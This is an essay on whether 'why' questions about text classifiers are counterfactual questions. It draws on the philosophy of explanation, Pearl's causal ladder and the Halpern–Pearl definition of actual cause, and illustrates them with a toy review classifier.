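# Counterfactual explanations of text classifiers, and whether "why" questions are questions about what would have happened otherwise

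## What a "why" question asks for, and what a counterfactual is

A text classifier is a program that gives a piece of writing one label from a fixed set. Email providers use classifiers to separate spam from ordinary mail, and companies use them to sort customer reviews into positive and negative. Most current classifiers learn from examples. Developers supply many texts with the right labels, and a training procedure adjusts many numerical settings until the program's labels mostly match the ones supplied. Nobody writes down the resulting rule, so when the program labels a review negative, neither the reviewer nor the developer can simply look up the reason.

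Researchers in explainable AI, the field that tries to make such decisions understandable to people, build methods for finding the reasons behind them. Many of these methods use counterfactuals, which are statements of what would have happened had some fact been different, such as "if the review had not contained the word 'bland', the classifier would have labelled it positive". They assume that "why did the model give that output?" and "what would have made it give another?" are the same question, or nearly the same. Judea Pearl, a computer scientist who developed a mathematical theory of cause and effect, classes why questions as counterfactual ones. Whether he is right depends a good deal on what a why question is, which philosophers were debating before anyone needed to explain a classifier's output.

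### A classifier small enough to read

Suppose a program reads restaurant reviews. It outputs "negative" if the review contains at least one of the words "bland", "rude" or "dirty", and "positive" otherwise. That is the whole program. Now give it two reviews:

- Review A: "The food was bland but the waiter was kind."
- Review B: "The food was bland and the waiter was rude."

The classifier labels both reviews negative. Review A seems easy to explain, because it contains "bland" and deleting that word changes the label. Review B contains both "bland" and "rude", and either word is enough for a negative label, so deleting just one changes nothing. Yet "it contains 'bland'" seems just as good an answer for review B as for review A. Neither word alone made a difference to review B's label, but it would be odd to conclude that neither had anything to do with it. The puzzle remains even when we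 know the rule completely, so it can't be due to the opacity of real classifiers.

### The question and its two parts

Most of the literature defines an explanation as an answer to a why question. In 1948 Hempel and Oppenheim, who held that to explain an event is to derive it from a general law, described scientific explanation as answering why questions. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Questions* entry, Sylvain Bromberger gave the first influential account of why questions themselves in 1966. On his view, a why question consists of "why" attached to a statement that the question presupposes is true. If someone asks why the toy classifier labelled "The soup was superb" negative, the right response is to point out that it didn't. A why question is therefore a request to explain something the questioner takes to be true.

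Bromberger also held that, roughly, a correct answer to a "why" question names the special circumstance that makes the case an exception to a simple rule. For example, no gas expands unless its temperature rises at constant pressure, its pressure falls at constant temperature, or some other condition on a list is met. To explain why a particular sample expanded, one cites the condition that applied. The toy classifier has a rule of the same form, since no review comes out negative unless it contains "bland", "rude" or "dirty". On this theory, "bland" answers the question about review A, and each of the two words seems to answer the question about review B. One can find these answers by checking the review against the list, without considering what would have happened if a word had been absent.

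Van Fraassen (1980) argued in *The Pragmatics of Explanation* that a statement is an explanation because of the question it answers. The wording of a why question rarely shows which question someone is asking. One has to know the topic (what happened), the alternatives the questioner has in mind, and the kind of reason wanted. If someone asks why the toy classifier labelled review A negative, one could reply that the review contains "bland", that a developer put "bland" on the list, or that the restaurant's manager wants to find complaints. All three replies could be true, but people usually want the first kind from an explanation of a prediction.

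The definition reached many AI researchers through Miller (2018), *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence*. Miller complained that most work on explainable AI relied on the researchers' own intuitions about what a good explanation is, although philosophers and psychologists had studied explanation for decades. He surveyed over 250 publications from those fields and took from them the definition of an explanation as an answer to a why question. He also took the traditional terms for its parts, the explanandum (the thing explained) and the explanans (what explains it). In the easy case above, the explanandum is that the classifier labelled review A negative, and the explanans is that review A contains "bland".

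### Rather than what?

Van Fraassen's favourite example is "Why did Adam eat the apple?", which he traced to unpublished work by Bengt Hansson. The question may mean "rather than some other fruit" or "rather than give it back to Eve". "Because he was hungry" is a fine answer to the second and no answer to the first. The alternative that a why question sets against what happened, the Q in "why P rather than Q?", is the contrast case. (Miller calls it the foil.)

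The usual account of how the contrast case picks out the answer is the philosopher Peter Lipton's difference condition, which says that an explanation of why P rather than Q must cite a cause of P that has no counterpart in the case where Q did not happen. In *Making a Difference*, Lipton borrows an example from David Lewis, who went to Monash University in 1979 rather than to Oxford. Monash had invited him, which explains the choice provided that Oxford had not invited him too. Lewis also went because he wanted to be among good friends, but he had good friends in both places, so this does not explain why he chose Monash over Oxford.

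The condition also applies to the classifier, which labels "The food was tasty and the waiter was kind" positive. If we ask why review A is negative rather than positive like this one, the answer is "bland", which has no counterpart in the positive review. The kind waiter appears in both, so he can't explain the difference. Review B is harder because any text that the classifier labels positive lacks both "bland" and "rude", so no contrast case can single out one of them. Lipton lists cases where several differences work in the same direction among the problems that a fuller account would have to solve.

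The difference condition, as Lipton first states it, is about an actual difference between two actual cases. He contrasts it with Lewis's proposal that one should cite a cause of P that would not have been a cause of Q had Q occurred. Suppose Monash and Oxford had both invited Lewis. The Monash invitation would pass Lewis's test, since it would not have caused him to go to Oxford, but it would not explain why he chose Monash. So a person could hold that every why question has a contrast case without holding that any why question is about counterfactuals.

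Lipton does bring counterfactuals back, however. When a doctor asks why Smith rather than Jones has a disease, he suggests, the doctor would ideally compare Smith with the same man without the disease. Nobody can observe that healthy Smith, so Jones serves as a substitute. With a classifier, we can get much closer to this ideal comparison by changing a word in a review and running the program again. I suspect this is a large part of the appeal of counterfactual methods in machine learning.

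### What would have happened otherwise

A counterfactual conditional has the form "if A had been true, then B would have been true". The "if" of elementary logic doesn't capture its meaning, because that "if" makes a conditional true whenever its first half is false, and the first half of a counterfactual usually is false. Nelson Goodman gave the example of a piece of butter that nobody had heated. "Had it been heated to 150°F, it would have melted" is true, and "had it been heated to 150°F, it would not have melted" is false, but both would be true under elementary logic. Robert Stalnaker and David Lewis proposed the classic solution, which is to consider the possible situations where the first half is true, take those most like the actual situation, and check whether the second half is true in them too.

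The phrase "most like the actual one" leaves a lot unspecified. For example, the counterfactual "if review A had not contained 'bland', the classifier would have labelled it positive" doesn't specify what replaces "bland". The label is positive if the replacement is "tasty" but still negative if it is "dirty". Until someone specifies the replacement, the counterfactual has no settled truth value, even if the classifier is a one-line program.

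The counterfactuals so far run forward, from a change in the text to a change in the label. Lipton observes that the question behind "why P?" often runs backward, to how things would have been different earlier if P had not happened. Backward counterfactuals are usually much vaguer. If a runner had lost the race, for example, it is hard to say what would have been different beforehand. On his view, a specific contrast case helps by holding part of the past fixed. Deleting either word alone from review B does not change its label, but the backward question has a definite answer if we hold the program fixed: review B would have contained neither word if it had come out positive.

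The phrase "counterfactual explanation" has two meanings in this literature. In one, it is a statement about causes in a causal model, an explicit description of what depends on what: review A came out negative because of "bland", and without that word it would not have. In the other, common in machine learning, it is a nearby input with a different label, which researchers find by an automatic search. "The meal was tasty but the waiter was kind" is a counterfactual explanation of review A in this second sense. But this text makes no claim about causes, and someone who did not know the program could not tell from it whether "bland" or "food" had mattered. Miller also warns that some authors use "the counterfactual" for the contrast case, which is an alternative outcome, whereas a counterfactual about causes starts from an alternative cause.

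### Faithful or merely convincing

An explanation is faithful if it correctly describes what produced the model's output, whether or not it sounds convincing. The classifier labels review A negative because the review contains "bland", one of the three words the program checks for. That explanation is faithful, but it may seem absurd to the restaurant's owner, especially when it is given for "The food was never bland", which the program also labels negative. Most people would more readily accept that review A is labeled negative because the reviewer was disappointed with the meal. This may well be true of the reviewer, but it is not a faithful explanation, because the program checks only for the words.

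Miller notes that a designer who wants to win a user's trust might prefer a less likely but persuasive explanation to one that conveys the true cause. He also separates explanation from justification, which gives reasons why a decision is good and need not describe how the system reached it. Asking people whether they like an explanation is therefore a poor test of whether it is faithful.

### Three versions of the claim

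The claim that "why" questions are counterfactual questions can mean at least three things, and evidence against one may not count against the others.

The strong version holds that a why question means the same as a counterfactual one. One clear case where the two differ would refute this claim of identity. One kind of case is a true counterfactual that does not answer the why question. *Contrastive Explanation and the Many Absences Problem* gives an example in which milk went off because Clover did not put it back in the fridge. The milk would also have kept if the Queen had put it back, but nobody would accept that it went off because she did not. Another kind of case is a correct answer whose matching counterfactual is false. "Because it contains 'bland'" may be such an answer for review B, if we accept it as correct. A defender can reply that the right counterfactual is a more complicated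 one, about removing both words. We then have to judge the reply by whether that counterfactual still captures what the questioner asked.

Van Fraassen rejects the strong version. In his account, the word "because" carries no counterfactual meaning and only signals that what follows is a reason of the kind requested. But he also describes a fatal road accident that a mechanic blames on the brakes and a town planner on the tall shrubs at the bend. The mechanic varies the brakes and holds the shrubs fixed, while the planner does the reverse, and van Fraassen calls the choice between them a matter of competing counterfactuals. His position is therefore compatible with the weak version, which says only that nobody can answer a why question without counterfactual information, whatever the question means. The weak version is harder to refute, because that would take a person or method that reliably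 gives correct answers without any information about what would have happened otherwise. Someone who has read the toy classifier's rule can name "bland" without testing any variation, but the rule determines the output for every variation, so a defender will say that this person already had the counterfactual information.

According to the contrast version, every why question contains an unstated "rather than". Miller accepts this and reports that most authors in the area do too, although in his paper Lipton claims only that many why questions are contrastive. Miller cites Van Bouwel and Weber as dissenters. They think that some why questions simply ask how a fact came about, and that a good answer traces an unbroken chain of causes without considering an alternative. A question that people can understand and answer fully in this way would count against the contrast version. Its defenders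 can always add "rather than not", but that makes the version nearly empty. Miller reports Lipton's argument that "why P rather than not-P?" calls for all the causes of P, so the contrast case no longer helps anyone choose among them.

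## Pearl's argument that "why" belongs with the counterfactuals

Pearl classes why questions as counterfactual because of the information needed to answer them. In *The Book of Why*, Pearl and Mackenzie sort causal questions into three levels, which they picture as the rungs of a ladder. One of their examples is a shop that sells toothpaste and dental floss.

- Association, written P(y|x), is the probability of y among the cases where we see x. By counting receipts, the manager can work out how likely a customer who buys toothpaste is to buy floss too.
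- Intervention, written P(y|do(x)), is the probability of y if somebody sets X to the value x, whatever would otherwise have determined it. The manager might want to know what will happen to floss sales if she doubles the price of toothpaste.
- Counterfactual, written P(y_x | x', y'), is the probability that Y would have been y had X been x, given that X was actually x' and Y was actually y'. Here the manager asks whether a customer who bought toothpaste at the ordinary price would still have bought it at twice the price.

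Old receipts are a poor guide to what doubling the price of toothpaste would do. If it cost twice as much in the past, there may have been a shortage, and every other shop may have charged more too. The manager could find out by charging double for a while and counting sales. But that won't settle whether the customer who has already paid the ordinary price would have bought the toothpaste at double, because nobody can repeat her choice with a different price.

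*On Pearl's Hierarchy and the Foundations of Causal Inference* (Bareinboim, Correa and colleagues, 2020) formalizes the ladder and lists "Why?" as a typical question of the counterfactual level, next to "What if I had acted differently?" Pearl (2022), in *What is Causal Inference*, also puts "Why?" at this level and glosses it as "Was it X that caused Y?"

### The steps of the argument

Pearl and Mackenzie give the reasoning through another example. Someone's headache has gone, and they wonder why. It might have been the aspirin they took, or something they ate, or some good news. To find out whether it was the aspirin, they would have to rewind history and see what would have happened without it. Written out as premises, the argument is roughly this:

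1. Someone who asks why an outcome occurred wants to know what caused it.
2. To judge whether X caused the outcome, one has to compare what happened with what would have happened without X.
3. The comparison is about a case where X and the outcome both occurred, so it has the form P(y'_x' | x, y), where x' and y' stand for the absence of X and of the outcome.
4. Observations and experiments do not, in general, determine quantities of that form.
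5. So why questions belong on the counterfactual level, above association and intervention.

Pearl's argument depends mostly on the claim that causal judgements need a comparison with what would have happened otherwise. Pearl and Mackenzie treat this claim as close to self-evident. In their reading of Genesis, Adam can't claim that Eve caused him to eat the fruit unless he can imagine a world in which she did not hand it to him. This example appeals to intuition rather than to the mathematics behind the ladder. The mathematics can establish that counterfactual quantities are distinct from interventional ones, but not that people who ask "why?" are asking for a counterfactual quantity.

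The gloss "Was it X that caused Y?" also narrows the question because it includes a possible cause, whereas someone who asks why their headache has gone may not have one in mind. Once somebody has thought of the aspirin, counterfactuals can be used to check whether it was the cause. They don't identify the possible causes to check. They also don't determine which of several true causes the questioner wanted to hear about, which was van Fraassen's point about the mechanic and the town planner.

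If the argument works, it supports the weak version of the claim, that nobody can answer a why question without counterfactual information. It gives no reason to think that why questions and counterfactual questions mean the same thing. The only contrast case it needs is the possibility that the outcome did not occur.

### How to compute a counterfactual

Stalnaker and Lewis evaluated counterfactuals by looking at the possible situations most like the actual one. Pearl replaces the comparison of situations with a calculation on a structural causal model. As Bareinboim and colleagues define it, such a model has four parts:

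- background variables U, whose causes lie outside the model;
- the variables V that the model accounts for;
- a function for each variable in V, which computes its value from its direct causes and its background terms;
- a probability distribution over U.

An intervention replaces one variable's equation with a constant. In *Structural counterfactuals*, Pearl (2013) writes Y_x(u) for the value Y would have had in situation u if X had been x. He defines it as the solution for Y when the constant x replaces the equation for X and the background variables stay at u. We rarely know u exactly, so in practice the calculation takes three steps, which Pearl calls abduction, action and prediction.

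1. Abduction: use what actually happened to update the probabilities of the background variables.
2. Action: replace the equation for X with X = x.
3. Prediction: compute Y from the changed equations and the updated background variables.

Pearl and Mackenzie's example is a firing squad. If the court orders an execution, the captain signals, and soldiers A and B both fire. Either shot is enough to kill the prisoner. Suppose the prisoner is dead and we ask whether he would have lived if A had held his fire. We infer from the death that the court gave the order (abduction). We then replace the equation that makes A obey the captain with "A does not fire" (action). The order still stands, so the captain signals, B fires and the prisoner dies anyway (prediction).

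The first step distinguishes a counterfactual from a plain intervention. Suppose the court orders an execution in one case in ten. If somebody stops A from shooting before anyone knows the court's decision, the prisoner dies with probability 0.1. If we already know that the prisoner died, the probability that he would have died without A's shot is 1. We make the same change to A in both calculations, but in the second we also use the fact that the prisoner died.

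Pearl argues that his method avoids some of the trouble with picking the world "most like the actual one". Most people accept that if Nixon had pressed the button, a nuclear war would have started. The philosopher Kit Fine pointed out that a world where Nixon pressed it but somebody had disconnected the switch, so that nothing happened, looks far more like ours. On Pearl's account we make only the change needed to get the button pressed, which doesn't include disconnecting the switch. But the method leaves some vagueness, since somebody still has to choose the word that replaces "bland" in review A.

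### Why experiments are not enough

The probability of necessity is a counterfactual quantity. It is the probability that an effect would not have occurred without the suspected cause, given that both occurred, or P(Y_x' = y' | x, y). Pearl's example is a lawsuit over a man who died after taking a drug. The court has to decide whether it is more probable than not that he would be alive but for the drug, that is, whether the probability of necessity is at least 0.5.

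The probability of sufficiency applies to cases where neither the cause nor the effect occurred. It is the probability that the effect would have occurred if the cause had been present, or P(Y_x = y | x', y'). In the drug case, it is the probability that the drug would have killed somebody who did not take it and lived. This probability can be 1 even when the probability of necessity is 0. In review B, "bland" has a probability of necessity of 0 because "rude" alone is enough for the negative label, but adding "bland" to any positive review is certain to turn it negative.

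Pearl says that no experiment can measure the probability of necessity directly, because nobody can test the same patient both with and without the treatment. Even a large trial may not determine it indirectly, and a small example shows why.

Let X be 1 if a patient gets a treatment and Y be 1 if the patient recovers. A fair coin toss for each patient sets the background variable U to 0 or 1, and the researchers assign the treatment at random. In model 1, Y = U, so the treatment does nothing. In model 2, Y = X XOR U, which means Y is 1 when exactly one of X and U is 1. In this model, the treatment cures every patient who would otherwise have stayed ill and harms every patient who would otherwise have recovered.

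| Coin U | Model 1, untreated | Model 1, treated | Model 2, untreated | Model 2, treated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | ill | ill | ill | recovers |
| 1 | recovers | recovers | recovers | ill |

In both models, half of the treated patients and half of the untreated patients recover, so P(Y=1|do(X)) is 0.5 for either value of X. Even a trial with a million patients could not distinguish the models, because the average effect of the treatment would be zero under both.

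The trial results are compatible with both models, but the models differ on whether a treated patient who recovered did so because of the treatment. Under model 1, her coin must have come up 1, so she would have recovered without the treatment, and the probability of necessity is 0. Under model 2, her coin must have come up 0, so she would have stayed ill without it, and the probability of necessity is 1.

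The example is extreme, and experiments are often more informative. If no untreated patient recovered, for instance, the treatment must have caused every recovery among the treated patients. Pearl notes that experimental and observational data together put bounds on the probability of necessity, and that these bounds sometimes determine it exactly.

Still, Bareinboim and colleagues prove that even complete data from one level almost never settle every question on the levels above. Complete observations leave some questions about interventions open, and the results of every possible experiment leave some counterfactual questions open. Here "almost never" means that exceptions exist, but a model picked at random has zero probability of being one. More data of the same kind or more computing power wouldn't settle the open questions.

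### What changes when the patient is a classifier

The theorem applies to someone who has only the data a system produces. Bareinboim and colleagues add that anyone who has the mechanisms themselves can compute any causal information, for example by simulation. The developer of a text classifier is in that position. Anyone with access to a classifier can also change a text and run it again, whereas a doctor can't go back and see how a treated patient would have done without the treatment.

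Many classifiers are also deterministic, so the same text always gets the same label. The equation for the label then has no background term, and there is nothing to infer about the classifier's response. To find out what label review B would have received had its text been "The food was tasty and the waiter was rude", we run the program on that text. The answer is "negative", whether we call it the result of an intervention or a counterfactual. Even when a program makes random choices, a developer can often save the random numbers and reuse them.

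In the firing squad example, we had to infer the court's order from the prisoner's death. When we ask what difference the word "bland" made to review B, the background that matters is the rest of the review, which we can read. So the premise that experiments do not determine counterfactuals, which holds for patients, fails for questions about specific changes to a text. This removes Pearl's reason for putting such questions above the level of intervention. They are still counterfactual, since they are about what the label would have been if the text had been different.

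The hidden part is how the text came about. Suppose the toy classifier labels "The food was tasty and the waiter was kind" positive, and we want to know whether the reviewer's good opinion of the service was a cause of the label. We need to know what the same person would have written after bad service. If she had called the waiter "rude", the label would have been negative, but it would have stayed positive if she had called him "slow", because the program does not check for that word. Her choice of words depends on facts about her that we can't learn from one review or by re-running the classifier. Benchmark designers can avoid this problem by generating texts from their own causal model, but nobody has such a model for a real customer.

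Lemberger and Saillenfest (2024), in *Explaining Text Classifiers with Counterfactual Representations*, build a structural causal model with exactly this division. They work with a text's representation, the long list of numbers into which a language model converts it before a classifier assigns the label. Their classifier has no background term. All the uncertainty lies in the representation, which they split into two parts. One part carries no information about the concept that a linear predictor could use, and the other carries the rest. (Their concepts include the gender or race of the person whom a text describes.)

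When Lemberger and Saillenfest change the concept, the first part of the representation stays the same. The second part depends on the first, the concept and a background term, and the model has a separate background term for each value of the concept. Abduction on a text about a woman therefore fixes the term for "woman" and leaves the term for "man" random. The counterfactual is then a distribution over possible representations, and Lemberger and Saillenfest use its average.

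Using separate terms is a modelling choice that we cannot test with the data. A model with one shared term would produce the same distribution of representations, both without intervention and after any intervention on the concept. Under that model, though, abduction would determine everything, so the counterfactual would be a single representation. The two-model problem therefore also arises in modelling how the text is generated.

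### Maudlin's objection

In a 2019 Boston Review piece on Pearl and Mackenzie's *The Book of Why*, the philosopher Tim Maudlin argues that interventions and counterfactuals don't belong on separate rungs of the ladder. In his example, you are holding a fragile Tiffany lamp over a stone floor while a fly buzzes around your head. You could let go of the lamp to swat the fly, but you foresee that the lamp would shatter, so you hold on. You have accepted a claim about an intervention, that letting go would break the lamp. Since you did not let go, you are also committed to the counterfactual that the lamp would have shattered if you had. Maudlin concludes that nobody can think causally without thinking counterfactually.

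Pearl answered five days later on his blog, Causal Analysis in Theory and Practice, in *On Tim Maudlin's Review of The Book of Why* (2019). He agreed that we can phrase interventions as counterfactuals, but said that we don't have to. For questions about population averages, a causal diagram and a rule for erasing arrows are enough, and a randomised trial can check the result. But some counterfactuals cannot be expressed in terms of interventions. Pearl's examples are whether a drug caused Joe's death and whether an employer is guilty of sex discrimination in hiring.

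The two-model example supports Pearl's formal point that the counterfactual level is distinct from the interventional level. Somebody could know every interventional probability in the example and still not know whether the treatment cured a given patient.

Maudlin's lamp is a special case, because anyone who drops a lamp like that on stone knows what will happen. Claims about interventions differ from counterfactual claims only when the background is uncertain and the actual outcome carries some information about it. Pearl and Mackenzie give a similar example, in which physicists test Hooke's law on hundreds of springs and then use it to say how long this particular spring would have been under twice the weight. A deterministic classifier is like the lamp and the spring, so Maudlin's view is roughly right for edits to a text.

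The dispute may not matter for "why". If Maudlin is right that causal thinking always involves counterfactual thinking, then anyone who answers a why question by naming a cause is committed to some counterfactual. That is close to the weak version, and it doesn't require a third level. A more serious objection would be that the counterfactual level isn't meaningful at all, and Bareinboim and colleagues cite the statistician Philip Dawid as a sceptic on this point. If no possible data could decide between model 1 and model 2, there may be no fact about what would have happened to the patient. For a classifier and a specified text there is such a fact, and anyone with access to the classifier can find it by running the classifier on that text.

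### A formal definition of "Why did this outcome occur?"

Pearl placed the why question on his ladder without giving it a formula of its own. Lee, Plecko and Bareinboim (2025) try to supply one in *Causal Explanations through Counterfactual Variable Attributions*. They distinguish why questions in ordinary language, which may be ambiguous, from formal "why queries". Given a structural causal model, a why query specifies the outcome to explain, the observed facts, and the variables that may figure in the explanation. They take from Lewis the view that explaining an event means giving information about its causal history.

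The usual way to measure a cause is to change one variable and see whether the outcome changes. Lee and colleagues point out that this fails when rain and a sprinkler both wet the grass, since the grass would be wet without either one alone. Their remedy is the natural total effect, which compares the actual outcome with the outcome when a whole set of variables Z takes other values:

NTE(Z, Y | u' → u) = Y_Z(u)(u) − Y_Z(u')(u)

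Here u is the actual situation, and u' is another situation that supplies the alternative values for Z. Everything outside Z keeps its actual background. There is rarely one obvious choice of u', so they average over situations, weighting each by how common it is. They then divide the effect among the individual variables using Shapley values, a method from game theory for sharing a joint result. Each variable's share is the amount it contributes when it is added to the variables before it, averaged over every possible order.

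Review B has the same structure as the wet grass. We count a negative label as 1 and a positive one as 0, ignore "dirty", and assume that nine reviews in ten contain neither "bland" nor "rude". Replacing either word alone with whatever an ordinary review has in its place doesn't change the label, because the other word still makes it negative. Replacing both changes the label nine times in ten, so the pair has an effect of 0.9. Whichever word comes first in the order contributes 0 and the other contributes 0.9, so each averages 0.45 across the two orders. Both words get credit even though neither made a difference alone, and most people would want that result.

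The averaging also favours unusual causes. Lee and colleagues mention a forest fire, where oxygen was as necessary as the lightning but few people would cite it. Forests without oxygen are so rare that the average hardly includes them. They prove that their method has three properties which, they say, no earlier method combines:

- it gives no credit to a variable that could not have affected the outcome;
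- it gives some credit, in all but freak cases, whenever any method that meets the first condition would;
- it gives more credit to more abnormal causes.

This adds precision, but it doesn't test the claim that why questions are counterfactual. Lee and colleagues assume that claim when they adopt a causal view of explanation and define the query in counterfactual terms. They also acknowledge that the contrast case can change the answer, but their why query provides no way to specify one. It averages over ordinary situations instead, which suits somebody who asks why something unusual happened better than somebody who has a particular alternative in mind.

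### Whether explainable AI has a ground truth

Karimi (2026) makes the broader claim, in *Position*, that explainable AI is "causality in disguise". He argues that the field has a ground truth against which to check explanations, namely the causal model of whatever system the question is about, but has made little effort to find it. Many others blame the field's large number of methods and conflicting measures of success on the lack of any ground truth.

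Karimi reduces the field to six questions and maps them onto Pearl's ladder. Two are about the data, two about how the model works, and two about individual decisions. He puts the last two, "Why does the model make a specific decision for a given input?" and "Why would the decision differ if the input had been different?", on the counterfactual level. His first theorem is that anyone who has the true structural causal model can answer all six questions, provided the model has no loops or unmeasured common causes and its background variables are well defined. His second is that a model that differs from the true one, in an equation or in the probabilities of the background variables, will give a wrong answer to at least one of the six.

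Both theorems depend heavily on their definitions. Karimi counts an answer as accurate and complete only if it matches what the true causal model implies, so it's no surprise that the true model is enough. For the second theorem, he assumes that any two different models disagree on at least one of the six questions, which is most of what he set out to prove. He denies that this makes the result a tautology, and argues that it sets an ideal for practical methods to approximate, much as statisticians measure classifiers against the best possible one even though they can rarely build it. That ideal may be useful, but a critic who thinks that some good answers to "why?" are not counterfactual would reject his definition of a correct answer, and the theorems give that critic no reason to accept it.

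Karimi concedes that explanations based on correlation may be good enough for spotting patterns or biases. He also reports the objection that people reason with intuitive theories of objects and forces, which structural causal models may represent badly.

For a classifier, part of the ideal is already achievable. Karimi treats a neural network as a structural causal model in which the layers and outputs are the variables, and the input and any outside randomness are the background. A developer has all of the model's equations and can compute the result of any change to them. But Karimi says nobody can follow billions of low-level variables, so researchers have to group them into larger ones that people understand. The developer could therefore answer every counterfactual question about the network's internal workings and still have nothing useful to tell a restaurant owner who asks why the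 classifier labeled a review negative.

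## Causes that are not necessary, and answers that are not counterfactual

Pearl's premise that causal judgements need a comparison with what would have happened otherwise is much older than his mathematics. In 1748 David Hume defined a cause as an object followed by another, where objects similar to the first are always followed by objects similar to the second. He then restated this as "if the first object had not been, the second never had existed", but the two definitions differ. The classifier labels every review containing "bland" negative, so in review B ("The food was bland and the waiter was rude") the word is a cause by Hume's first definition. It is not a cause by the second, because "rude" alone would have produced the same label.

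Courts use something like Hume's second definition. Under the but-for test, carelessness is a cause of harm only if the harm would not have happened without it. In an English case from the 1960s, a night watchman with arsenic poisoning went to a hospital, but the doctor on duty did not examine him. He died a few hours later. The court found the hospital negligent but not liable, because he would have died even with proper care.

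David Lewis built a theory on Hume's second definition in his 1973 paper *Causation*. In his terms, one event depends on another if both occurred and the first would not have occurred without the second. A cause must be linked to its effect by a chain of dependence, but the effect need not depend on it directly. Suppose a guard shoots a prisoner, and a second guard would have fired if the first had not. The prisoner would have died either way, so his death does not depend on the first guard's decision to shoot. But by the time the bullet is in the air, the second guard has stood down, so the death depends on the bullet. The bullet depends on the first guard's decision, so the decision is a cause of the death.

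### Two kinds of counterexample

Review B is a case of overdetermination, in which two factors are present and either would have been enough. Lewis declined to use such cases to test his theory, because he had no firm opinion on whether each factor was a cause. Judges have to decide such cases. In 1927 the Supreme Court of Wisconsin ruled on a case in which a fire started by a railway had merged with another fire and destroyed a man's property. Either fire alone would have done the damage, so the railway's fire was not a cause under the but-for test, but the court still held the railway liable.

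In preemption, one factor produces the effect just before another would have. In an example from the philosopher Ned Hall, two children, Suzy and Billy, throw rocks at a bottle. Suzy's rock gets there first and shatters it. Billy's aim was perfect too, so the bottle would have shattered without Suzy's throw. Almost everyone agrees that Suzy broke the bottle and Billy didn't, which makes this a harder case for Lewis than overdetermination. His chains of dependence don't help, because Billy's rock is right behind Suzy's, so the shattering doesn't depend on Suzy's rock at any point in its flight.

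Preemption can also happen inside a classifier. The toy program could search the whole text for all three words and then combine the results, or it could read from left to right and stop at the first word on the list. On review B, the second version stops at "bland" and never reads "rude", so "rude" is preempted, like Billy's rock. Both versions give the same label to every possible text, so nobody can tell them apart by editing reviews and comparing the labels.

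### The Halpern–Pearl repair

The computer scientist Joseph Halpern and Pearl tried to handle both kinds of case with structural causal models. They revised their definition over several years, and Halpern later simplified it. Chockler and Halpern, in *Explaining Image Classifiers*, use the simplified version, in which X = x is an actual cause of an outcome if it meets three conditions:

1. X = x and the outcome both occurred.
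2. There is another value for X, and a set of other variables, such that the outcome would not have occurred if X had taken the other value while those variables kept their actual values.
3. No smaller part of X = x meets the first two conditions.

If the set of variables in condition 2 is empty, this is the ordinary but-for test. The definition repairs that test by letting us hold some variables fixed.

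For Suzy and Billy, the model needs variables for who throws and whose rock hits. Suzy's rock hits if she throws it, Billy's rock hits if he throws it and hers does not hit, and the bottle shatters if either rock hits. Suzy's throw is a cause because, if we hold fixed the fact that Billy's rock did not hit and suppose that she does not throw, neither rock hits and the bottle survives. Billy's throw is not a cause because, without it, Suzy's rock still hits the bottle, whichever other variables we hold at their actual values. By the same reasoning, "bland" is a cause of the label in the program that stops early, and "rude" is not.

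In the program that searches the whole text, neither word preempts the other. Removing only one of them from review B doesn't change the label, but removing both does, so the two words are jointly the actual cause.

Under Halpern and Pearl's original definition, each word would have been a cause by itself, because we could set the other variables, within limits, to values they did not actually have. If we suppose that "rude" was absent, "bland" makes the difference. But this freedom gives bad results in other cases. Mark Hopkins and Pearl described a prisoner who dies if A loads B's gun and B fires it, or if C loads and fires his own gun. A loads B's gun, B does not fire, and C shoots the prisoner. On the original definition, A's loading was a cause of the death, because it would have mattered if B had fired and C had not. Halpern's later version avoids this by holding other variables only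 at their actual values, so we cannot suppose that B fired.

All the versions still test a counterfactual, which we can compute from the model's equations. But Halpern and Pearl gave up the idea that the test concerns what would really have happened without the cause. If Suzy had not thrown, Billy's rock would have hit the bottle. To show that her throw was a cause, we have to consider a case in which she doesn't throw and Billy's perfectly aimed rock still doesn't hit it.

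The verdict also depends on which variables the causal model includes. If we record only who threw and whether the bottle broke, Suzy's and Billy's throws become equal parts of a joint cause. Someone who can only edit reviews and see the resulting labels has a similarly limited model, and will count "rude" as part of the cause even if the program never reached that word.

### How one word can explain review B

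"Because it contains 'bland'" should sometimes be a full answer for review B, and Halpern's definition of explanation, which differs from his definition of cause, allows this. A fact explains an outcome relative to a set of situations, usually those the questioner considers possible. Bringing about the fact must produce the outcome in all of them. Wherever the fact and the outcome occur together, part of the fact must also belong to an actual cause of the outcome, though other facts may complete that cause. The explanation must contain nothing superfluous, and it must be possible for the explanation and the outcome to be true together.

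Chockler and Halpern illustrate this with an election in which three people can vote for a candidate or abstain, and one vote is enough to win. If A and C vote for her, the cause of her victory is the pair of votes, but either vote alone explains it. A simplified version of the definition, which other researchers had used to assess explanation methods, required the explanation to contain the whole actual cause. Chockler and Halpern show that under this version, the only explanation of the victory would be that all three people voted for her, even though A's or C's vote alone would have been enough. They note that images have several explanations too. A classifier might label a picture "cat" because of the ears and nose, or because of the tail and hind paws.

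So "bland" explains review B's label, and so does "rude". Each word counts as an explanation mainly because it is sufficient for the label. Chockler and Halpern prove that the condition about actual causes follows from the other conditions when the inputs don't influence one another, the situations cover every combination of inputs, and some combination would have changed the outcome. We could then find the explanation without asking whether the label would have been different without "bland". We would still need other counterfactual information, namely that the label would have stayed negative if "bland" had appeared with different surrounding words.

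### When too much is necessary

The but-for test also counts too many things as causes. The toy classifier would not have labelled review A ("The food was bland but the waiter was kind") negative if the reviewer had never been born, or if she had written in French, since the word list is English. Her birth and her use of English were therefore necessary for the label, but nobody who asks about the label is looking for them. Lewis regarded the choice among causes as a separate matter and left it out of his 1973 theory.

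One proposal uses a comparison with normal cases. Miller (2018), in *Contrastive Explanation*, retells an example from the philosopher Germund Hesslow, in which a barn burns down after someone drops a lit cigarette in the hay. The fire also needed oxygen, dry hay and the absence of sprinklers. Hesslow compares the barn with a reference class, here other barns, and sets two conditions on an explanation:

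- if the cause had been present in the other cases, they would have had the same outcome;
- if the cause had been absent in this case, it would not have had that outcome.

The cigarette meets both conditions. Oxygen fails the first, since other barns contain oxygen and don't burn. If we compare review A with ordinary positive reviews, "bland" passes because adding it to any of them would make the label negative. Being written in English fails because the positive reviews are in English too.

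Both of Hesslow's conditions are counterfactuals, so we can still use counterfactuals to choose among necessary conditions. But his second condition is the but-for test, and neither word in review B passes it. The counterfactuals also don't determine which cases to compare. For example, in a factory that keeps oxygen out of its furnaces, an oxygen leak would be a good explanation of a fire.

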